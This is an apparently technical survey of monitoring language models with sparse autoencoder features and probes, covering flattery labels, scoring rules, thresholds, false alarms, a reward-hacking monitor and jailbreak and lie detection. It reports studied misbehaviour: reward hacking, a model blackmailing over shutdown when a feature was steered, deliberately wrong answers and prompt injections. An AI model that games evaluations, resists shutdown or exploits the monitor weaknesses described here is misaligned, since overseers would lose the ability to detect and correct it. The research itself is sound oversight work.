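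Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. The result therefore shows that counterexamples exist, but not how often they occur in real conversations. A feature that fails the test could still be a useful detector, as long as its label mentions the phrases it responds to.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. In their simplified model, a reasoning text contributes a fixed cue, such as "wait", along one direction. The reasoning itself varies so much from text to text that it spreads over many perpendicular directions. If the training penalty is λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values, the best size for each activation is

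$$|z_i| = \max\big(|h_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

where hᵢ is the amount of the hidden state along direction *i*. Suppose the cue has length 3, and the reasoning also has length 3 but spreads evenly over 100 directions. Each of those directions then holds 3/√100 = 0.3. With λ = 1, the cue survives at 2.5 and the other 100 activations are all zero. The model assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, so it leaves out how training finds them, but it does show why a stock phrase is easier to capture in one feature than the behaviour that accompanies it.

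### Testing a label in five steps

Before testing a "flattery" feature, a developer should write down what counts as flattery, here praise that the work doesn't deserve. They should also fix the activation above which the feature counts as active, and use texts that played no part in writing the label. The tests then run in this order:

1. Matched pairs that differ only in the concept. A user submits a weak poem. One reply praises it lavishly, and another of the same length and layout judges it fairly. Matching prevents accidents like the question marks in Smith and colleagues' data.
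2. Paraphrases without the key words. The developer rewrites the flattering replies without "brilliant", "amazing" and other words from the feature's strongest examples. One might now read "I put my own notebook away after reading this."
3. Innocent uses of the same words. These include "brilliant sunshine" as well as lavish praise for a poem that deserves it. The reply to the good poem can be identical to a flattering one, because hidden states also depend on the poem that came before it.
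4. Other languages and formats, such as German translations and bulleted lists.
5. Steering. The developer adds the feature's decoder direction while the model reviews new weak poems, then compares the reviews with those from an unmodified run and from a run with a random direction of the same length.

The monitored model should write some of the flattering replies itself, because its features may activate differently when it flatters someone than when it reads other people's flattery.

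The results below are invented.

| Test | Flattering replies on which the feature is active | Other texts on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 46 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Paraphrases without praise words | 14 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Praise words about something else | | 12 of 25 |
| Deserved praise | | 21 of 25 |
| Matched pairs in German | 21 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Matched pairs as bulleted lists | 44 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

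In the matched pairs, the feature catches 92% of flattering replies with a 4% false alarm rate, but it catches only 28% when the flattery is paraphrased. It is also active on deserved praise almost as often as on flattery. A more accurate label would be "strong words of praise, mainly in English".

The difference affects how often an alarm is right in use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are flattering. From the matched-pair results, the developer would expect 18 correct alarms and 39 false ones, so about one alarm in three would be right. But suppose half the flattering replies avoid the usual praise words, and 100 of the other 980 replies use those words without flattering. The feature would then produce about 12 correct alarms and 101 false ones, so only about one in nine would be right.

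Small tests like these can expose a wrong label, but they can't establish a false-alarm rate for live use. Two false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. Setting a threshold for live monitoring requires testing the feature on far more ordinary text.

For the steering step, suppose that 38 of 50 reviews contain "brilliant" when the developer adds the feature's direction, compared with 4 in the unmodified run and 5 with the random direction. Suppose also that the model's average mark for the poems is 6 out of 10 in all three runs. The feature would then promote words of praise without raising the model's marks, which is consistent with the corrected label.

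### Why steering tests a different property

A reading depends on the encoder direction wᵢ, and steering depends on the decoder direction dᵢ. If *y* is some measure of the output, such as the score for a particular next word, adding a small amount γ of the decoder direction changes it by roughly

$$\Delta y \approx \gamma \; (g \cdot d_i)$$

where *g* describes how strongly *y* depends on each number in the hidden state in this context. The formula for a feature's activation doesn't contain *g*, and the formula for steering doesn't contain wᵢ. A feature can therefore detect a concept accurately and have no influence on the answer, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without causing it. It can also influence the output strongly when someone adds its direction, yet be inactive in most replies that show the behaviour.

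A preliminary May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that activated when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both had green-related examples and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Steering a feature on only one prompt can therefore make it look irrelevant when it affects answers to other prompts.

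Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. One feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and random ordering averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes lowered the score only slightly, to 0.446. Adding the later features that each feature feeds, instead of the promoted words, lowered it to 0.381, and all three kinds of information together gave 0.355.

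Labels based only on activating texts would therefore have helped little in choosing between these features. There were few groups, and Anthropic chose them because their members looked alike, so typical features may be easier to tell apart. The "green" features also came from a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of network, not a sparse autoencoder.

The same note applies the method to several features related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses, and only one of the features made it blackmail the person when strengthened. That feature fed later ones that seemed to concern acting on desperation, whereas the others fed features about discussing it. A label can blur this distinction between mentioning and acting. The experiment doesn't measure how often the effective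 feature is active when a model misbehaves without steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, label features using datasets that people have already sorted by topic. They measure how often each feature is active within a text, predict the topic from that frequency, and label the feature with the topic that gets the best adjusted F1 score. Because it relies on F1, this method also suits monitoring. Features chosen purely for detecting a topic were also surprisingly good at steering towards it. With their full selection method, steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, on the steering benchmark AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

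Selecting features by their effect on the output also helps steering. On AxBench, Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.47 for two layers of Gemma 2 9B by keeping only features with high output scores, compared with 0.29 and 0.39 without the filter. Earlier work had reported 0.19 and 0.14, so the filter explains only part of the gain over those results.

A change under steering doesn't necessarily confirm a label either. Ma and colleagues strengthened three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. The steering might have disrupted reasoning specifically, or it might have done general damage, as in Goodfire's pirate test. The protocol includes a random direction to help distinguish these possibilities. For an alarm, the reading tests matter most,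 because a feature that reliably detects flattery is useful even if it has no effect on the reply. A developer needs the steering result before saying that the feature helped cause the flattery or trying to prevent flattery by suppressing the feature.

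## Turning token readings into a flag

A monitor that reads 50 features over a 1,000-token reply produces 50,000 numbers, which software has to reduce to one decision about whether to flag the reply. This requires a rule for combining the readings from different tokens into one score, a threshold for that score, and, if the monitor watches several features, a way to combine them. Bad choices here make the alarm useless even if the features are labeled accurately.

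### From many tokens to one score

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules for combining a trained probe's token scores into one score, and they also work for feature activations. The simplest take the maximum, the mean or the last token's score. Another slides a window along the text, averages the scores inside it at each position, and keeps the highest average. A "softmax" rule takes a weighted average in which higher scores count for more, so its result lies between the mean and the maximum.

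The table applies four of these rules to invented readings of one feature in four replies of 1,000 tokens.

| Readings in the reply | Maximum | Mean | Highest 20-token average | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on one token, 0 elsewhere | 12 | 0.012 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 on 40 tokens in a row, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 0.24 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 on 40 evenly spaced tokens, 0 elsewhere | 6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 on every token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

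The maximum gives the highest score to a single strong reading, which could come from a dangerous option in a command or just from the word "lie" in a quotation. The mean gives a higher score to a weak but constant reading, such as one from a flattering tone throughout, and the dangerous command has almost no effect on it. The sliding window gives a high score to a sustained passage, perhaps a paragraph on how to mislead an auditor, but a very low score to the same amount of activation spread over the reply. The last-token rule misses any activation that ended earlier. It makes more sense at a fixed point, such as the end of the prompt.

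Taking the mean can miss a short piece of misconduct in a long reply. If the 40-token passage occurs in a 200-token reply, the mean is 1.2, but in a 4,000-token reply it is 0.06. Taking the maximum makes false flags more likely in long replies, because every extra token is another chance of a high reading.

A live monitor can apply the maximum immediately, by raising the alarm at the first token above the threshold. The mean of the whole reply isn't final until the reply ends. A running average is available after every token:

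$$r_t = \lambda\, r_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t$$

Here *a*ₜ is the feature's activation on the current token, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old readings fade. With λ = 0.9, a single activation of 12 raises the running average by only 1.2, while 40 activations of 6 in a row raise it to 5.9. A monitor can also average over a fixed span, such as the first 64 tokens or the reasoning before the answer, which gives a decision at a known point but misses any later activations.

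A cumulative sum is better suited to weak evidence that continues for a long time. It adds up the amount by which each reading exceeds an allowance *k*, and never falls below zero:

$$c_t = \max(0,\; c_{t-1} + a_t - k)$$

With *k* = 0.5, the constant reading of 1 raises the sum to 500 by the end of the reply, while the single activation of 12 raises it to 11.5, and it then shrinks back to zero. The rule fails if *k* is below the ordinary level of the readings, because the sum then grows on every text. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this mistake in a related monitor, which uses a model's token probabilities to detect failing reasoning. The monitor's first baseline was 0.15, although the score averaged 0.23 on healthy texts, and it raised an alarm on 93–95% of all generations.

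### Setting the threshold

Since features differ in their usual range, a developer collects ordinary replies, applies the same scoring rule to each and sets the threshold from the results. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, write this as

$$\tau = \min\{\tau' : \text{share of healthy replies with an alarm at } \tau' \le \beta\}$$

where β is the false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy replies that the monitor may flag. With 1,000 calibration replies and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 10th-highest score.

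This gives only a rough estimate of the future false-alarm rate. Even if live replies resemble the calibration set exactly, the true rate for that threshold could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Calibrating for a limit of 0.01% takes far more than 10,000 replies, since only one in 10,000 would exceed the threshold.

Percentile thresholds can also fail for rare features. If a feature is active in fewer than 1% of the calibration replies, the 99th percentile of its maximum activation per reply is zero, so a rule that flags everything above that percentile flags every activation, however weak. The developer then needs a larger calibration set or a minimum activation.

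The calibration set should also match live use in language, format and length. Position in the reply can matter too. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scores windows of 64 tokens and compares each with reference windows that end at a similar position. If 4 of 999 reference windows score at least as high as the new window, its tail probability is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. A new window starts every 32 tokens, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. According to the paper, calibrating by position doesn't remove the resulting dependence between them.

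Calibration doesn't always produce the intended false-alarm rate. Raising the e-CUSUM monitor's baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile on healthy texts, made it much more selective, but its false-alarm rate was still about 20%, against a nominal 5%. The baseline came from the distribution of single-token scores, which doesn't determine how a sum over many dependent tokens behaves. Calibrating on the final score of each whole reply avoids this error.

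### How false alarms add up

Suppose a feature wrongly exceeds its threshold on 0.1% of tokens. If tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token reply is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

To keep the rate at 1% per reply, the feature could exceed its threshold on only about one token in 100,000.

Real tokens aren't independent. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature activates, later hidden states still point along its decoder direction more than usual. This effect lasted longer in natural documents than in texts they assembled from unrelated sentences. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, the same 0.1% of tokens forms a tenth as many separate runs, so about 10% of 1,000-token replies contain one. In the extreme case where the feature is above the threshold for all of a reply or none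 of it, 0.1% of replies contain a false alarm.

Averaging also removes less noise when readings are correlated. The random noise in an average of 1,000 independent readings is about 32 times smaller than in a single reading. If each block of ten neighbouring tokens has the same noise, the noise in the average is only ten times smaller.

Several features cause a similar build-up. Twenty independent features that each flag their top 1% of ordinary transcripts flag

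$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

between them. If the features always flag the same transcripts, the total is 1%, and if they never overlap, it is 20%. Features for deception, concealment and manipulation probably overlap a lot. Long transcripts push the total down too, since they give every feature more chances of a high maximum and so attract several flags at once. To keep the total at or below 1% regardless of the overlap, each feature may flag only 0.05%.

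In the flattery example, 2% of replies were bad, but serious misconduct may be much rarer. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, a million transcripts contain 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would flag 90 bad transcripts and 9,999 good ones, so only 0.9% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.009% of good transcripts. Correlation between tokens doesn't change this result, because these rates apply to whole transcripts.

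A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also detects 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement is smaller if both checks fail on the same texts, such as novels about spies.

### One feature or a weighted set

The simplest way to use several features is to raise an alarm when any of them exceeds its own threshold. This suits a concept that the autoencoder has split among features, but it adds up their false alarms. A weighted set combines them before applying a threshold:

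$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i f_i\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression learns the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Weights can be negative, so one feature can cancel another. If "deception" has a weight of 0.5, "fiction" has a weight of −0.6, and *b* = −3, a deception activation of 8 alone gives a probability of 73%. If the fiction feature is also active at 5, the probability falls to 12%. The negative weight prevents many false alarms on stories, but it would also suppress the alarm when someone presents real deception as a story.

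A weighted set of features is a trained classifier, so accidental differences between the two groups of training examples, such as the question marks in Smith and colleagues' data, can cause it to misclassify text.

### A reward-hacking monitor on three models

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. Reward hacking means exploiting weaknesses in how an evaluator scores a task instead of doing what the designer intended, such as by stuffing an essay with keywords a grader looks for.

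Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B were fine-tuned using LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). For each model, a control adapter was trained on ordinary instructions from the Stanford Alpaca dataset and a hack adapter on the School of Reward Hacks dataset. Four more adapters were trained on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

The monitor read the last four layers of each model. For each layer, Wilhelm and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,000 features on hidden states from the control and hack adapters. They put the feature activations on a common scale and compressed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many features with a smaller number of mixtures that keep most of the variation. A logistic regression then estimated the probability *p*ₜ,ₗ that token *t* at layer *l* came from the hack adapter. The final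 score averages over all tokens in a span *T* and all monitored layers *L*:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,l}$$

The monitor flagged a reply if this score was at least 0.5. The span was the whole answer when the model answered directly, and the reasoning section when it reasoned first.

The average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in training, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama and less clearly for Qwen. The classifiers had seen only the control and hack adapters, so this is some evidence that they generalise to the mixtures. Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the monitor's verdicts on direct answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that judged whether each answer was gaming the evaluation. The F1 scores were:

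| Reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores are hard to interpret because the table doesn't show what giving every answer the same label would score. If a share π of the answers belongs to F1's target class, putting every answer in that class scores 2π/(1 + π). Flagging every answer would therefore score 0.90 on an adapter for which GPT-4o labels 82% of answers as hacks. The perfect control scores suggest that F1 may treat honest answers as the target class in at least some rows, since F1 for hacks is undefined when there are no hacks. In that case, calling every answer honest would score 0.95 on an adapter with 10% hacks. The 50%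 adapters are probably the most informative, because giving every answer the same label would score only 0.67 if half their answers were hacks.

The training labels are a bigger problem. Every token from the hack adapter was labeled as reward hacking, even a "the" in an honest sentence. The two adapters were trained on different datasets, so they may also differ in tone, length and formatting, and the classifier could use any of these. Giving both adapters the same test prompts removes differences in the input but not in how the adapters write. A better test would compare the monitor's scores on honest and hacking answers from the same adapter.

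GPT-4o was given only the output, so if the monitor correctly flagged a hack that GPT-4o missed, the comparison would count it as an error. Agreement with GPT-4o therefore can't confirm Wilhelm and colleagues' argument that internal readings can reveal reward hacking when the output still looks harmless.

PCA also removes much of the appeal of using features, because it mixes many of them into each classifier input. A high score then has no readable label unless someone traces it back through the weights.

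### When the signal appears

The same study measured timing by averaging the token probabilities in blocks of 64 tokens, within reasoning sections of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. In Llama, the probability started high and declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late for the 5% and 10% adapters and was more even for those with more reward-hacking data. These patterns were similar at every reasoning length.

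For Llama and Falcon adapters trained with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, the average probability was higher during reasoning than in direct answers. For Qwen, the difference was smaller or negative. The type of text could explain part of these differences, but the control adapters' scores stayed low in both cases, which is evidence against a general shift in scores.

Wilhelm and colleagues present these results as evidence that monitoring can work during generation. The token probabilities are available then, but the tested decision uses their average over a whole span, so it can't be made until the span ends. For a reasoning section, that is before the final answer and could be early enough to block it, but for a direct answer it is too late. They also don't mark where the hacking begins in each reply, so an early rise shows only that the signal appears near the start of the reasoning,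 which may be before or after the hacking starts.

De Negri and colleagues show how much that distinction can matter. They studied replies that fall into endless repetition, because this failure has a clear first token. Their monitors are linear probes, but the evaluation would work just as well for features. They sampled replies from three models, ten to each of 3,630 prompts, had Claude Sonnet 5 mark where the loops began, and checked the test examples by hand. They set thresholds that allowed alarms on 5% of healthy validation replies. At those thresholds, the probes for Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B usually raised their first alarm before the loop, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, while the probes for Mistral 7B mostly raised it after the loop had begun.

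AUROC hardly reflected these differences. For one type of probe on Apertus, it stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the share the probe flagged of the 256 tokens before the loop was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that fires only when a reply reaches its length limit also had a nearly perfect AUROC, since looping replies always run to the limit, but it can never give a warning. Response-level AUROC is based on each reply's highest score, which usually occurs deep inside the loop, so it contains almost no information about the first alarm.

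A monitor that flags random tokens will sometimes do so before the failure, so an early alarm isn't necessarily a warning. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each probe with random alarms that have the same false-alarm budget. Wilhelm's timing curves would need a similar comparison, along with marked starting points, to support a claim of early warning.

### Anthropic's training monitor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor whose flags start an investigation, as a way to deal with false alarms.

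Anthropic first trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline wrote contrastive pairs (texts that differ in a chosen concept) and used them to find matching features. The concepts included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and awareness of being in a test. Researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

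They periodically sampled transcripts from the model's post-training and took each feature's maximum activation on each transcript. They flagged a transcript if the maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. After another filter for notable or worrying behaviour, people reviewed the most concerning clusters.

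The maximum is a sensible choice because an AI agent can do something harmful in a few tokens of a very long session. It also makes false alarms common, and the later stages have to remove them. If Anthropic used 20 independent features, the first stage would flag 18% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of features or the share of flags that survived each stage, so the monitor's precision is unknown. The monitor did find real misconduct, including a search through files for grading criteria, but these cases don't show how much it misses.

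This monitor scored sampled training transcripts, not live output. Its first stage could run during generation, because a program can compare each new activation with a stored threshold. But clustering requires a collection of transcripts, and human review is too slow to stop a reply. A live version without those steps would produce far more false alarms than the complete process.

The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same procedure, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, again for sampled post-training transcripts. Both the Mythos and Opus 4.8 cards add that Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor exposed but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also reversed the order, starting with transcripts that other methods had flagged. It gave a Claude-based investigator access to the feature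 readings and told it to look for conflicts between the model's internal state and its stated reasoning.

### Autoencoders for longer stretches of text

Scoring rules can smooth noisy readings, but they can't recover a concept that the autoencoder never learned. An ordinary autoencoder has to reconstruct each token separately, so many of its features represent particular words and formatting. Some newer designs learn from a unit other than the single token.

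In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the hidden states over one turn of a conversation and train an autoencoder to reconstruct the average. Details that change from token to token mostly cancel out, while topic, style and other lasting properties remain. With 128 active features, a 1,000-token turn has 128 readings instead of 128,000.

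This design, trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 1.58 million turns, reconstructed averaged hidden states with a squared error of 9.7% of the average's squared length. An ordinary autoencoder had an error of 35.5% on the same averages, so a developer can't simply average the hidden states and reuse an existing autoencoder. On single tokens, the new design's error was 180%, which is worse than the 100% that an output of all zeros would give.

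In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the model answers 95. The ordinary autoencoder's main features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while one of the turn-averaged features was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, and it doesn't show whether the feature would be inactive on the correct answer, 88. The feature may simply activate on a type of puzzle that chatbots often get wrong.

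Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When Claude had to identify the right turn from ten using only the turn's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging therefore loses specific details, which could include the one dangerous command a monitor needs to catch. The full average is also unavailable until the turn ends.

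Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of whole turns. One of their designs, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average hidden state of a chunk. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average hidden state of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favours information that the two chunks share. They trained both on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and compared them with token-level autoencoders trained on the same text.

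In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a stable meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, against 17.2% for the ordinary autoencoder. The difference was larger in a test of backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%. This is encouraging because Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to phrases like these. With the cue words intact, a token-level design had the highest detection rate. A live monitor could get regular readings from 32-token chunks, although the study tested finished documents rather than chat replies in progress.

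Persistent autoencoders update after every token, so they suit live monitoring better. Luo and colleagues built the running average into the autoencoder and trained a separate λ for each feature, up to a maximum of 0.999. With λ = 0.9, an activation loses half its weight in about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.999, in about 690. In their autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, most features had short memories, and a small group had long ones. Adding a running average to an already trained autoencoder worked less well than training the features and their λ values together.

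Luo and colleagues tested the design on prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They trained a linear probe to recognise an injection from the features active at the end of the untrusted text, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary and short-memory features worked best at the start, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while the 1% of features with the longest memories kept a clearer signal. The test used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the attacker's intended action.

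A long memory makes a feature's state slow to respond. With λ = 0.99, an activation of 10 initially raises the state by only 0.1, and after 100 tokens at that level the state is still only 6.3. A false reading also takes a long time to fade. A monitor would probably need short-memory features to detect the injection and long-memory ones to keep track of it. The experiment replayed the agent's text, written by Llama 3.3 70B, through Gemma 2 2B, so it tested an outside monitor's memory of the injection and not the agent's own hidden states.

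## Feature readings compared with trained probes

Testing a feature's label and setting a threshold both require labelled examples of the behaviour. A developer who has those examples can also train a linear probe on the same hidden states. The probe takes no more computation to run than one feature, because each needs a single dot product per token. Features are therefore worth using in a monitor only if they detect the behaviour better or provide something that the probe can't.

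Published comparisons involve three kinds of detector. A single-feature detector reads the activation of one labelled feature. An SAE probe is a classifier trained on the activations of several features, from a handful to all of them. A raw probe is a classifier trained on the hidden state itself. An SAE probe can work well even when a single labelled feature performs poorly, so its success doesn't show that any one label is reliable.

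### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In Google DeepMind's March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues compared all three on prompts in which the user wants something harmful. Some of these prompts contained a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They counted a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so a detector couldn't succeed just by predicting refusals.

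The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from the Alpaca instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts: three role-plays and a string of characters found by automated search. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This prevented a detector from relying on alarming vocabulary.

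The held-out test used prompts from different sources than the training data, including a set of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless transformations (such as repeating the text in capitals) that were absent from training. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make this test harder. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 held-out examples.

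All the detectors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the held-out prompts. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't cleanly separate even the training examples. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind. Five features were enough to close most of the gap. But on the held-out prompts, the SAE probes were clearly worse than the raw probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

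The researchers suspected that the autoencoders caused the gap between the feature readings and the raw probe. The original Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat model were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new ones entirely on chat data was no better, and neither was adding the experiment's own prompts to the training mixture.

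The raw probe also benefited from the features, because the team had used them to find and remove accidental differences such as the question marks in the harmless prompts. Without that cleaning, the probe might have done worse on held-out data. The experiment tested users' prompts, so it is more direct evidence for checking a prompt before the reply begins than for monitoring misconduct that develops while the model writes.

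### What the reconstruction result shows

An SAE probe could fail because 20 features are too few, or because the autoencoder has lost the relevant information altogether. To distinguish these explanations, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each hidden state. This probe has as many inputs as the raw probe, so the small number of features can't explain a worse result. Its AUROC was lower than the raw probe's by these amounts:

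| Autoencoder | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the raw probe's AUROC is 0.999, a loss of 0.048 leaves about 0.951. The probe on the reconstruction would then rank a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the raw probe. The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, so the reconstruction keeps enough information to recognise the training examples, but it seems to lose part of the signal that also works on new jailbreaks.

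The raw probe's score shows where that signal can go. If *v* is the probe's direction and ε the reconstruction error, then

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot \hat{x} + v \cdot \varepsilon$$

A detector that reads only the reconstruction never receives the second term. Even a small reconstruction error can contain most of a weak signal.

The experiment doesn't fully prove that the information was lost. The probe on reconstructions was trained separately, so it may have learned a different direction that worked equally well in training but generalised less well. Training a probe on reconstructions of the held-out prompts would help to settle this. If that probe succeeded, the information would still be present, and the original training data would have been insufficient to find it.

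Chat tuning reduced the held-out reconstruction loss by about a fifth, yet it closed about half the gap for feature-based detectors. This suggests that chat tuning mainly gathered the relevant information into fewer features, rather than preserving much more of it.

Results on artificial data are another reason not to rely on reconstruction quality. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the true features were known, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

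### Other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no datasets because a single task can happen to suit one method. The questions included whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained five kinds of classifier on the last token's hidden state in Gemma 2 9B, and trained SAE probes on 16 or 128 features from the same token.

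For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and then compared the two choices on fresh test data. A developer could follow the same procedure in practice, and it prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test.

With up to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them among the candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which features might help, with as few as two training examples, very uneven classes or up to half the training labels wrong. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, a raw probe often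 generalised better.

Irrelevant features explain part of this failure. In one task, classifying whether a sentence mentions a living room, the eight features in an SAE probe included one for living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. A third task, classifying whether historical figures were politicians, seemed to need all eight features.

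*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports much larger gaps on SAEGuardBench, a jailbreak detection benchmark that compares eight methods on six datasets.

| Language model | AUROC, raw probe | AUROC, SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman attributes the gap to the training objective, which favours directions with high variance and can discard weak ones that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. That fits the reconstruction result for Gemma 2 9B. But lost information alone should reduce a detector's score only to chance, about 0.5, and the Llama 3.1 8B score is slightly below that. A poorly matched autoencoder or a change between training and test data could also have contributed. The project page doesn't explain how the features were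 pooled across tokens, which can change such comparisons considerably. The direction of the result agrees with the Google DeepMind study, but I put much less weight on the size of the gaps.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found almost no gap between the two kinds of probe in detecting lies. They trained both on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For a second comparison, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, and read the hidden state at the end. They trained these probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression in both comparisons.

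| Kind of lie | Raw, new kind of lie | SAE, new kind of lie | Raw, same kind plus question | SAE, same kind plus question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
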